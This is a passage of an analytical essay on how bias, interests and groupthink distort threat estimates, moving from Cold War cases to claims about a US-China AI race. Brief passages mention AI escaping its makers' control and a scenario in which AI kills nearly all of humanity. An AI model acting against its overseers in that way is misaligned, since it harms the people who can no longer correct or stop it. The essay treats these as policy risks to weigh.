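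Team B's treatment of submarine detection shows how its reasoning could go wrong. Soviet scientists had worked since the 1960s on ways to find American missile submarines without listening for them, for example by detecting magnetic disturbances. Nobody had seen a working system. Team B found this "difficult to understand" after so much spending, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. The spending was evidence that Moscow wanted such a system. But the lack of any sighting could only count against its existence, since analysts are at least as likely to see nothing when there is no system as when there is one. Team B had a better point when it objected that official analysts ruled out Soviet success for ten years while admitting large gaps in their information, although the official forecast was right.

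Team B's argument about the Backfire bomber had a different flaw, because it used Team B's own forecast as evidence of Soviet intentions. The main dispute was whether the Soviets meant to use the bomber against Europe and China or against the United States. Team B acknowledged that the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, rarely practiced refueling and flew the bomber on fairly short missions, all of which pointed to Europe and China. It then predicted that the Soviets would have built perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, and argued that this was more than they would need for nearby targets alone.

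### What Team B got wrong

The CIA retrospective compares Team B's judgments with what later became known:

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | Perhaps 500 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile intercontinental missiles | Program would continue, and the Soviets might convert shorter-range SS-20s | No SS-16s deployed and no SS-20s converted |
| Economic limits on nuclear forces | None in sight | Military spending grew about 2 percent a year from 1976, and weapons purchases hardly at all |
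| Civil defense | Could probably keep losses "acceptable" | CIA estimated 15 million immediate deaths with full sheltering and evacuation, 85 million with little or no preparation |

The figures for bombers and missiles don't depend on Garthoff's opinion of Team B, whose politics he disliked. The last row, however, compares one estimate with another.

The separate panel on missile accuracy also made the official estimate worse. Analysts measure accuracy by the distance from the target within which half the warheads should land. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet archives to check the American figures. In 1974 American agencies thought the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads could do no better than about 470 meters. The panel challenged this, and later estimates generally used about 400. The Soviet figures were 650 to 700 meters,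 so even the original estimate had overstated Soviet accuracy. For the next generation of missiles, American agencies estimated 220 to 280 meters, while the Soviet figure was 350 to 400. Garthoff attributes this later error to American readings of Soviet missile tests, so the panel may not be responsible for both errors.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) praised the two technical panels as the most constructive part of the exercise. The senators could not have known what was in the Soviet archives, and their praise shows how easily a more pessimistic estimate can be mistaken for a more careful one.

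### What its defenders say it got right

Team B's defenders can reasonably point out that the CIA had missed the Soviet missile buildup of the 1960s and had recently concluded that Soviet military spending was about twice its earlier estimate. An internal CIA review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the charge of constant underestimation "far too simplistic" but found Team B "close to the mark" in complaining that analysts did too little to understand Soviet motives. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified still affect American assessments of rivals.

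Former Soviet officials later gave evidence for both sides. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, published a 1995 study for the Pentagon that drew on interviews with them. Moscow sought more missiles than the United States, and it kept open the option of striking first if an American attack seemed imminent. So Pipes was right that Soviet strategy did not copy American strategy. But the officials said they wanted the missiles because they feared falling behind. A Soviet Defense Ministry study in 1968 had found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. The officials also said that arms factories pushed through more weapons than the armed forces had asked for, though the 1995 study's sponsor was not entirely convinced of this. If the officials were right, the size of the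 arsenal was a poor guide to what Soviet leaders planned to do with it.

The senators disagreed about the method. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose critics in order to find out why earlier estimates had failed, and said that in 1962 a similar panel should have consisted of people who had doubted the missile gap. Gary Hart thought worst-case analysis had "real value" but should not be the main basis of the official estimate, which should give the CIA director's best judgment of what would probably happen. Both can be right, because a panel that argues one side can expose weak assumptions as long as readers don't mistake its argument for a balanced judgment. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee couldn't judge the quality of the estimates without asking which was accurate. His objection is fair, but the later evidence on accuracy mostly counts against the side he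 was defending.

### Hidden projects, stolen models and sudden leaps

Three worst cases come up often in discussions of Chinese AI: a secret AGI project, the theft of an American model, and a sudden leap when AI takes over AI research. All three are possible, and a government should plan for them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that any American government project prepare detailed responses to model theft and to a rival's AGI. Including a scenario in a plan doesn't mean that it has happened or probably will.

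Claims about hidden projects invite the same mistake as Team B's claim about submarines. China has money, talent and a motive for secrecy, so someone could take the lack of any visible AGI project as a sign that it is well hidden. How much the silence counts against a project depends on its size. Suppose an analyst starts at 10 percent and thinks outsiders would notice a huge data center project 70 percent of the time. If they notice nothing, the probability becomes

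0.10 × 0.30 / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.03, or 3 percent

Outsiders might notice a small team using borrowed chips only 10 percent of the time, so the estimate for such a team would fall only to about 9 percent. A worst-case scenario should therefore specify the hidden project's size, because a small project is easier to hide but would also have more difficulty overtaking the American companies.

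Theft is a more immediate worry. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The finding is a strong reason to guard the weights as if thieves were already trying, but it is weak evidence that China has them. The American accusations against six Chinese companies concern training on the output of American models, which doesn't require the weights. A thief would also need enough chips to make full use of a stolen model. An agency that assumes China already has every American model is putting the American lead in models at zero without any new information about China.

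A sudden leap is the hardest of the three to dismiss, because AI already speeds up research at American companies and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that dangerous abilities could appear with little notice. But neither point shows that China would make the leap first. The most frightening scenario combines all three. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden project, a 20 percent chance that such a project has stolen a leading model, and a 20 percent chance that it then makes a leap before anyone notices, the chance of all three is 0.4 percent.

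### The race has a worst case too

Even a threshold of 0.4 percent may be too high if a miss would mean permanent domination by a rival. When a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1 percent. The best argument for worst-case reasoning about AI is that few other technologies could plausibly do so much harm so quickly, and a government might not get a chance to correct its mistake.

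However, the argument holds only if the response is fairly safe, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is not. If the first country to build superintelligence could defeat any military, rivals would have reason to attack before that country finished. A system that powerful would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge might gain enough power to end democracy at home.

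These dangers change the calculation. Suppose losing to China would cost 100 units and a false alarm 1, so the threshold for racing is about 1 percent. Now suppose racing itself carries a 5 percent chance of a disaster that also costs 100, whether or not China is racing. Racing is then worthwhile only if

100p > (1 − p) × 1 + 0.05 × 100

which requires p to be above about 6 percent. If racing would prevent a Chinese victory only half the time, the threshold rises to nearly 12 percent.

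Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, so they can't show which worst case is worse. They think the United States and China would both prefer restraint if each could verify that the other was complying. Someone who thinks China would race regardless, or that verification wouldn't work, could accept every danger they describe and still choose to race. But that person needs an estimate of what China is doing, and can't get one by assuming the worst.

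Other precautions carry much less risk. Guarding model weights, watching for large data centers and preparing for a rival's announcement could all be worthwhile even if the threat had a 1 percent chance of being real, and a government could stop any of them if the threat turned out to be imaginary. A race is harder to stop, which is why Hastings-Woodhouse wants any American AGI project to have, from the start, the option of abandoning it.

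## Do budgets, careers and commercial interests bias the assessments?

Some people gain when an estimate assumes the worst. In the late 1950s the U.S. Air Force wanted several thousand long-range missiles. It was also Washington's main source of estimates of how many the Soviet Union would build, and those estimates were far too high.

### How an interest gets into an estimate

An agency whose budget depends on a threat has a reason to find that threat large. This can bias its work even if nobody lies, because managers can hire people who already take the threat seriously, and can question reassuring drafts harder than alarming ones. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, cites the historian John Prados, who concluded from the Cold War that promotions went to analysts who served their organization's interests. Optimistic reports can serve those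 interests too. During the Vietnam War, superiors had military analysts write "Headway Reports" that contained only signs of progress.

Career concerns can bias analysts even in an agency that gains nothing from a threat. A surprise attack leads to hearings, while people usually forget a danger that never appeared. Suppose a missed threat and a false alarm would do the country equal harm, so an analyst should warn when the chance of a threat is above 50 percent. If a miss would do four times as much damage to the analyst's career as a false alarm, it is safer for the analyst to warn whenever the chance is above 20 percent.

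Companies often supply both the information about a threat and the product that would counter it, so an official who ignores the sales pitch may also miss good evidence.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November the United States formally estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection edited by Bird and Bird, that there was no solid evidence for the figure.

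Kaplan traces the 500 to an earlier mistake about bombers. The Air Force had expected about 500 Soviet long-range bombers, assuming that the factory in Moscow built them in batches of ten. CIA economists studied photographs of the planes and found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none in between, so the factory was building batches of five. When the bomber forecast proved wrong, Air Force analysts in effect replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number.

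By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told CIA director Allen Dulles that the real number was much higher. An interagency committee under an Air Force colonel found nothing to support this and suspected that Lanphier's sources had counted shorter-range missiles. But Lanphier was right that six tests didn't fit a forecast of hundreds of missiles within a few years, since Convair thought a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready. He wrongly concluded that the CIA had missed tests, when in fact the forecast was too high.

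By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so widely that the formal estimate gave their forecasts separately.

| | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast | About 200 | 700 |
| CIA forecast | Between the other two | 400 |
| Army and Navy forecast | About 50 | 200 |
| Launchers the Soviets actually had | 4 | 91 |

The order matches the agencies' interests. A large Soviet force justified a large American one, which the Air Force would run, while the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money. Few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the Army and Navy's low numbers seriously, partly because they could see what the two services had to gain. The head of naval intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had the atomic bomb. Yet the Army and Navy's forecast was the closest to the truth, and dismissing it as self-serving was a mistake.

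Money explains only part of the error. The Air Force's forecast for mid-1963 was 609 missiles too high, but the CIA's was still 309 too high, even though the CIA had no missiles to buy. The forecasts assumed that the Soviets would deploy their first ICBM widely, but it was unwieldy and could not hold its fuel for long, so they deployed only a few and waited for better designs. The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, may also well have sincerely believed that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, which would have required many missiles.

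Lowering the estimate drew political criticism. At a hostile Senate hearing in January 1960, Lyndon Johnson asked Dulles why the "yardstick" for measuring the threat had changed. Since 1958, Stuart Symington, a senator with presidential ambitions and a former Secretary of the Air Force, had been accusing the administration of underestimating the danger.

People with no wish to exaggerate could also pick up the Air Force's bias. After 1958 the government stopped sending the formal estimates to contractors, so analysts at RAND, which the Air Force sponsored, mostly saw the Air Force's own figures. They checked whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviets attacked with only 150 or 250 missiles, and thought this was cautious because they did not know that some agencies were predicting 50.

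The first fully successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. The argument continued, because the missiles could still be somewhere the cameras had not looked. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and missiles, claimed that the Soviets were hiding them in barn silos and medieval monasteries. By the summer of 1961 satellites had covered enough of the country to show that many suspected sites were either not missile sites or barely under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing. In September a new estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force still dissented, predicting much faster growth than the other agencies did.

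### Leaders who want a particular answer

Rovner defines politicization as manipulating estimates to reflect policy preferences. Leaders sometimes do this directly, by demanding changes and offering rewards or threatening punishment, or indirectly, by letting analysts know what they hope to read.

Rovner argues that leaders politicize intelligence, even though they can ignore what they dislike, because agencies control secret information, which makes their public support unusually persuasive. A president who has committed to a controversial policy wants that support, and an estimate full of doubts doesn't provide it. Rovner compared episodes from Vietnam, the Cold War (including Team B) and the Iraq war, and found that domestic politics explained politicization better than how closely agencies worked with leaders or depended on them. This finding doesn't rule out Prados's point about promotions,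 and budgets could still skew estimates when no president needed help selling a policy.

Joshua Rovner said in an SMU interview, *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, that politicization leads analysts to present patchy information with unrealistic confidence. An unhedged sentence, such as the one about China's aims in the 2026 threat assessment, is therefore worth checking, though it may have an innocent explanation.

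Pressure can also make a threat look smaller. Rovner's *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?* discusses complaints by Pentagon analysts that military officials had reworked their conclusions to show progress against ISIS.

In a more recent dispute, the Trump administration wanted to deport members of a Venezuelan gang under a wartime law, which depended on whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* describes news reports that a senior aide to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, asked analysts to "rethink" their assessment. PBS reported that Gabbard fired two top intelligence officials after the release of a memo that found no coordination between the government and the gang. Her office said the officials had opposed Trump and that she was ending politicization.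 Whatever the reason for the firings, an analyst working on Chinese AI could have taken them as a warning, even though the dispute was about Venezuela.

### Who invokes China, and for what

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China. A companion article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, sets out much of their case. It follows the race argument from 2017 through testimony, advertisements, company submissions and lobbying campaigns, and matches what people said about China with what they wanted from Washington.

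| Who | What they said | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, 2018 | Limits on uses such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones | Lighter rules |
| A campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
| OpenAI, 2025 | American AI must prevail over Chinese "autocratic" AI | More data centers, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
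| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI | A larger Pentagon AI budget |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | China could surpass the United States if it built powerful AI first | Tighter chip controls |
| Nvidia | America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world | Looser chip controls |

The researchers found that the argument had helped advance goals ranging from military contracts to weaker regulation, and that it rested partly on misconceptions about what China was doing. They acknowledge that some people who make the argument are sincere. In one of their examples, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch."

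This method is good at showing that claims fit interests but weaker at showing that interests produced them, because the researchers chose statements that mentioned China and did not set out to count the times companies left it out. The AI Now Institute had earlier described similar arguments against antitrust and privacy rules, so more than one group has identified the pattern. Politicians use the argument too. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, while Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down."

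Commercial interests don't all favor the same policy. Nvidia sells chips, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would buy them. The two companies have used the rivalry with China to argue for opposite positions.

Safety advocates also have interests, though often in a cause rather than in profit. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded RAND and CSET, where people who feared that China might reach AGI first helped shape the Biden administration's chip controls. Other safety advocates want the United States to slow down, and their case is stronger if China isn't racing. Rendall and colleagues argue both points. Transformer's article warrants similar caution, because the publication's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The article discloses this and still lists the foundation among those who promoted the race, which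 makes it somewhat more credible.

A self-serving claim can still be true. According to *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026), OpenAI reported in June 2026 that people in China had used its models in influence operations aimed at American debates about AI. OpenAI needs data centers, so it gains if opposition to them looks foreign. But it also has records of how people use its models, which outsiders don't have. Domino Theory reported that the China scholar Samm Sacks thought Chinese state media were probably exploiting views Americans already held. That is compatible with OpenAI's claim, since an operation can be real and change few minds. Domino Theory also described a nonprofit, linked to OpenAI and Palantir executives, that was paying influencers to stoke fear of China.

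### How many chips can Huawei make?

The closest modern parallel to the missile gap is the dispute over Huawei's AI chips. A report that Nvidia gave the American government estimated that Huawei would sell a million AI chips in 2025, according to figures obtained by The Wire China. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend chips that year (quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*).

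Nvidia had a large stake in the answer. New licensing rules for its H20 chip, designed for China, had already cost it billions of dollars in unsold stock, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). If Huawei could supply China anyway, the controls would hurt Nvidia and achieve little. Kessler's low figure also suited his office, since it suggested that the controls he ran were working. He added that Americans should not have "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly. He may have believed this, but the warning would also have protected him if his figure proved too low.

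The two estimates may measure different things. Kessler estimated how many chips Huawei could produce, while Nvidia estimated how many it would sell. Huawei could also sell chips containing parts it had stockpiled from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. SemiAnalysis, which does not make chips, expected that stock to run out within nine months but thought Huawei's Chinese supplier would have enough capacity to replace it, which supports part of Nvidia's case.

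In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a stronger chip than the H20. Officials had reportedly concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" of its 910C chips in 2026, compared with 600,000 in other reports (Tom's Hardware). They had also reportedly found that a Huawei system with 384 chips performed as well as one of Nvidia's best, which used 72. The House Select Committee on China (2025) challenged that claim in a letter to the Commerce secretary. The administration's estimates had risen sharply in six months, and the new ones supported the new policy. Chinese factories may have improved, or officials may have looked for figures that fit the decision, though the reports don't show that anyone told them what to find.

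Counting chips also made Huawei look stronger than it was. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argued for keeping the controls, assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 but still estimated its computing power at about 4 percent of Nvidia's, as Epoch AI did. So Nvidia could have been right about the number of chips and still left officials with the wrong impression.

### Chinese agencies and companies

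Chinese institutions can use the American lead in the same way. China's 2017 AI plan listed a lack of "high-end chips" as one reason the country was behind, and the industry ministry then made AI chips a priority (*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018)). The diagnosis was correct, even though the ministry stood to gain money and authority from it.

Chinese companies have conflicting reasons to exaggerate. A chip maker seeking Beijing's support has reason to stress how far ahead the Americans are, but has to tell customers that its own products are nearly as good. An AI laboratory that wants permission to buy from Nvidia has reason to say that Chinese chips are inadequate. An American analyst who hears only one of these messages will misjudge the industry. Outsiders can't easily tell how much these claims affect Beijing's own estimates, because Chinese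 agencies don't publish forecasts of rival programs that could be checked against results.

### Telling bias from sincere belief

Timing gives some evidence of whether commercial interests biased warnings about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that China might win the race to AGI, and started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay. The fund had grown to $45 billion before it collapsed in July 2026, according to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026). Putting money behind his argument suggests that he believed it. But the fund invested mainly in energy, chips and data centers, so it was a bet on the growth of AI, and neither its success nor its collapse shows whether he was right about China. Eric Schmidt likewise chaired the commission that warned in 2021 of losing AI leadership to China, and founded a military drone company two years later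 (Responsible Statecraft). Both men started their ventures after giving their warnings, but they could have foreseen the opportunities, so the timing is only a clue.

A change in someone's interests is more revealing. If Nvidia got every license it wanted and still gave the same high estimates of Huawei's output, that would suggest it believed them. Investigators could also compare what a company tells officials with what it tells investors, who can sue if it misleads them. A government agency could check whether analysts change their forecasts when they transfer to an office with a different budget. An estimate that goes against the interests of the people who made it, as the Wiesner panel's did, is also good evidence that they believed it.

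None of these tests shows whether an estimate is right, and collecting estimates from people with opposing interests doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The Air Force, CIA and Army-Navy forecasts for mid-1963 averaged 433 missiles, almost five times the actual number of launchers.

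## Do small circles of like-minded experts narrow the debate?

The Air Force and the CIA both predicted far too many Soviet missiles, partly because both assumed that Moscow would deploy its first ICBM widely. People who share an assumption can't correct one another on it, even if their interests differ. The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known account of how this happens inside a group. He used the term groupthink for a cohesive group's tendency to agree without fully examining alternatives.

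### Janis's theory

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), Janis studied four American failures: the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the escalation in Vietnam. He compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

Janis thought groupthink was likely when a close-knit group had little contact with outsiders, members with similar backgrounds, a leader who announced a preference early, and no set procedure for comparing options. According to The Psychologist, he reasoned that stress made it worse because decisions about war provoke emotional "hot" thinking, and people escape the stress by searching less and explaining warnings away.

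Irving Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members of the group believe that they can't fail and that their cause is moral. They explain away bad news and stereotype the enemy. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and shield the leader from unwelcome views.

Arthur Schlesinger, who later raised the alarm about Soviet cybernetics, was one of Janis's examples. He opposed the Bay of Pigs plan in private memos but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, acting as a mindguard, took him aside and told him to stop pushing his objections because the President had made up his mind.

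### Many examples, few tests

Janis knew how his cases had ended when he chose them, so he could easily have found symptoms of groupthink in the failures and overlooked them in the successes. Other researchers later found groupthink in Ford's decision to sell the Edsel and NASA's launch of Challenger. But they carried out fewer than two dozen empirical studies in the theory's first 25 years, according to *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*.

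Studies of Janis's groupthink theory don't support the whole model. In a 1977 laboratory test, Matie Flowers found that groups whose leaders pushed their own solution proposed fewer options and used fewer facts, but that cohesion, which is central to the theory, made no difference. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) called the evidence "at best, mixed." In *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), Aldag and Fuller compared the theory with Maslow's hierarchy of needs, another popular model that inspired research that later challenged it. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, was more favorable and thought the theory was still useful for suggesting research. But when Rose (2011) reviewed the field in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

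Outsiders should be slow to diagnose groupthink from a few symptoms. All 12 members of the U.S.-China commission supported its call for an AGI program, which could reflect groupthink, but people also agree when the evidence is good or when each has privately reached the same mistaken view.

### What newer experiments found

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne asked the narrower question of whether groups correct three habits that make individuals more hawkish. These are valuing an offer less because a rival made it, assuming that a rival did harm on purpose, and gambling to avoid a loss. In three large experiments, the researchers compared people deciding alone with groups of equals and groups that had a leader.

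Neither diverse nor similar-minded groups showed significantly less bias than individuals. The more diverse groups did no better than the similar-minded ones and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Wayne told the Harvard Gazette that the work challenges the idea of groups as "a panacea for improving decision-making." But the groups weren't more biased than individuals either, so the results give little support to Janis's idea that the group itself is the problem.

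Wayne, Mitsuru Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes did find a harmful effect of groups in *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025). They had people judge an adversary's resolve, or willingness to stand firm, and then gave them new information about its actions. Groups initially rated its resolve significantly higher than individuals did, and changed their minds less afterwards.

Suppose an official working alone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing would refuse any limits on AI, while a committee puts the chance at 60 percent. Beijing then accepts inspections of a data center. In this invented example, the official might lower the estimate to 35 percent and the committee only to 52, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 17 even though both saw the same concession.

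Experiments like these usually test members of the public instead of officials. That may matter less than it seems. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how much the two groups differ.

Tyler Jost, Kertzer, Eric Min and Robert Schub collected records of 2,685 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and estimated how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was. The more hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after accounting for the president's own views. Presidents may also invite more hawks when a crisis already looks dangerous, so advice probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

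Larger numbers can still help. UC Merced's *LeVeck in ISQ* (2018) describes bargaining experiments in which larger groups that voted on their offers avoided costly failures more often than individual foreign policy experts. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* cites an experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues in which pooling the answers of a few small discussion groups was more accurate than averaging the guesses of thousands of people. The groups worked separately, so one group's mistake didn't spread to the others. Janis had similarly advised leaders to give the same question to several independent groups.

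### Ten analysts and one source

Experts can also share a mistake without meeting or suppressing any doubts. In an insular network, people read and cite the same few works, so their agreement looks like independent confirmation.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Beijing has a secret AGI program, or odds of 1 to 4. An analyst then reports that the program exists, and such a report is three times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. The odds become 3 to 4, or a 43 percent chance. Now suppose that ten analysts report the program.

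Ten separate sources: 1/4 × 3¹⁰ ≈ 14,800/1, or 99.99 percent

One shared source: 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or 43 percent

An official who mistakes the second situation for the first will be almost certain of something that is probably false.

Most real cases fall in between, because analysts add some knowledge of their own. For numerical estimates, such as the length of the American lead, statisticians can work out how many independent analysts a group is worth. If n analysts are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is r, the answer is

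n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With ten analysts and a correlation of 0.8, that is 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2 analysts.

An analyst who checks a shared source before citing it adds some information, but readers can seldom tell who has checked. A devil's advocate who has read the same essay as everyone else won't help much. An agency would do better to trace each claim to its original source and count it once.

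### How the race story traveled

The most influential recent version of the race story is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 after he left OpenAI. He estimated that the computing power used for the best models was growing about threefold a year, and that better methods contributed about another threefold gain. Together, these gains came to roughly tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. A comparable jump had taken OpenAI from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4, so Aschenbrenner thought another could produce AGI around 2027. Automated researchers might then do a decade's work in a year or less.

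His case about China was weaker. He argued that China could build power plants and data centers faster than the United States and could steal American methods. He also predicted that Beijing would make an extraordinary effort once it recognized the importance of AGI, but that prediction doesn't show what Chinese leaders had decided.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, turned similar ideas into a month-by-month story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland and three others. In the story, Beijing begins to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026 and steals a leading American model early in 2027. American officials conclude that they must keep going or, in a line that Lindsay quotes, "catastrophically lose to China." The story has two endings. Safety measures lead to a wonderful future in "Slowdown," while AI kills nearly all of humanity in "Race."

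The scenario was presented as one plausible path, but its details can be checked against events. There is no public sign that Beijing nationalized AI research in mid-2026, and Chinese companies were still releasing competing models that autumn.

Both works reached people close to power. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo on his podcast when their work came out. Ivanka Trump recommended *Situational Awareness* to her followers in September 2024. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* has an ending in which racing destroys humanity, but when Douthat asked about pausing AI, Vance worried that China might not pause too and that Americans would end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

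Eric Schmidt had a hand in several older versions of the story. He chaired the national commission on AI that reported in 2021, wrote the 2020 essay on Chinese AI with Graham Allison, and co-wrote Henry Kissinger's last book. Lindsay says the book assumes that AGI will be decisive and that states will therefore rush to build it first. Someone who read the report, the essay, and the book would have found three warnings from respectable sources that shared a contributor.

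These links show how the story could spread, but not how many officials it persuaded. Lindsay thinks *AI 2027* captures fears that are common among defense intellectuals, who may have held them before reading it. The U.S.-China commission made its recommendation five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, but the timing doesn't prove that the commission got the idea from him. Companies also had commercial reasons to repeat the story, whoever wrote it.

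### Did it crowd out other views?

Graylin says the "dominant narrative" in Washington's AI policy circles is that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage. He thinks people who believe this also tend to treat Chinese AI as one state-directed project, even though the companies mostly compete with each other to survive. By his account, neither the US nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025.

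Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues, as Rendall and colleagues do, that there is little evidence of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence and that talk of one could help bring it about. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) complain that presidents and technology executives have repeated "a single refrain" about beating China to the frontier. The Stimson Center published their article in its Red Cell series, named after a unit the CIA set up after the September 11 attacks to challenge assumptions. Klaassen and McDonald think putting AI to work matters more than building the best model, and that China may be years ahead in using it. They also cite a survey in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States.

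Klaassen and McDonald's article challenges less than its title suggests, because they replace a race to invent AI with a race to deploy it and still ask how the West can win. Other critics object to the whole discussion. Grba (2025) argues that speculation about AGI feeds industry, academic research and politics, and Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that it draws attention away from people AI is already harming.

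The race story may be the most common one in Washington, but policymakers there have also heard plenty of disagreement. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described the AI debate as "battles among deeply divided factions," some worried about the far future, some about present harms and some about revenue. Jeffrey Ding and Kyle Chan have both made the case to Congress for diffusion. President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that a few months' lead in AI will decide everything.

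### What the small circle got right

Believers in fast progress can reply that their small circle saw what the wider expert community missed. Aschenbrenner's forecasts about the technology have mostly held up, while the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected far too little progress. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned that "breathtaking performance on some tasks" might not lead to general intelligence. That could still prove correct, but it would have been a poor guide to the next three years.

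One weakness in Janis's theory of groupthink is that a group with an unpopular idea may need some insulation from critics while it develops the idea. For example, people who spent the early 2020s talking mainly to skeptics would probably have underestimated AI.

But a circle's correct forecast may also be luck. If 20 small circles each make a bold forecast with a 10 percent chance of coming true, and the forecasts are independent, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will come true. Aschenbrenner's record is better than a single lucky guess because he got several related things right. He was less reliable about who would have the technology, so an official could reasonably trust his circle on how fast AI will improve but consult others about what Beijing wants.

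### Circles among the doubters

People who doubt the race also share sources and personal ties. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*. Shakeel Hashim, another of its authors, edits Transformer, which published the companion article. Steve Hsu's impressions of Beijing reached many readers through Gwern's summary, which Hsu then had to correct. Klaassen and McDonald rely on Ding for their claim that deployment matters more than small gains in performance, so their article does not test that claim independently.

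Repeated estimates raise the same problem. Graylin puts the American lead in AI models at two to three months, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University gave China Daily almost the same figure. Readers can't tell whether the two men reached their estimates independently.

China specialists have a better reason to share sources, since the number of official documents is limited. Five specialists who cite the same Five-Year Plan are closer to the evidence than five Americans who cite the same American essay, but they are still relying on a single document.

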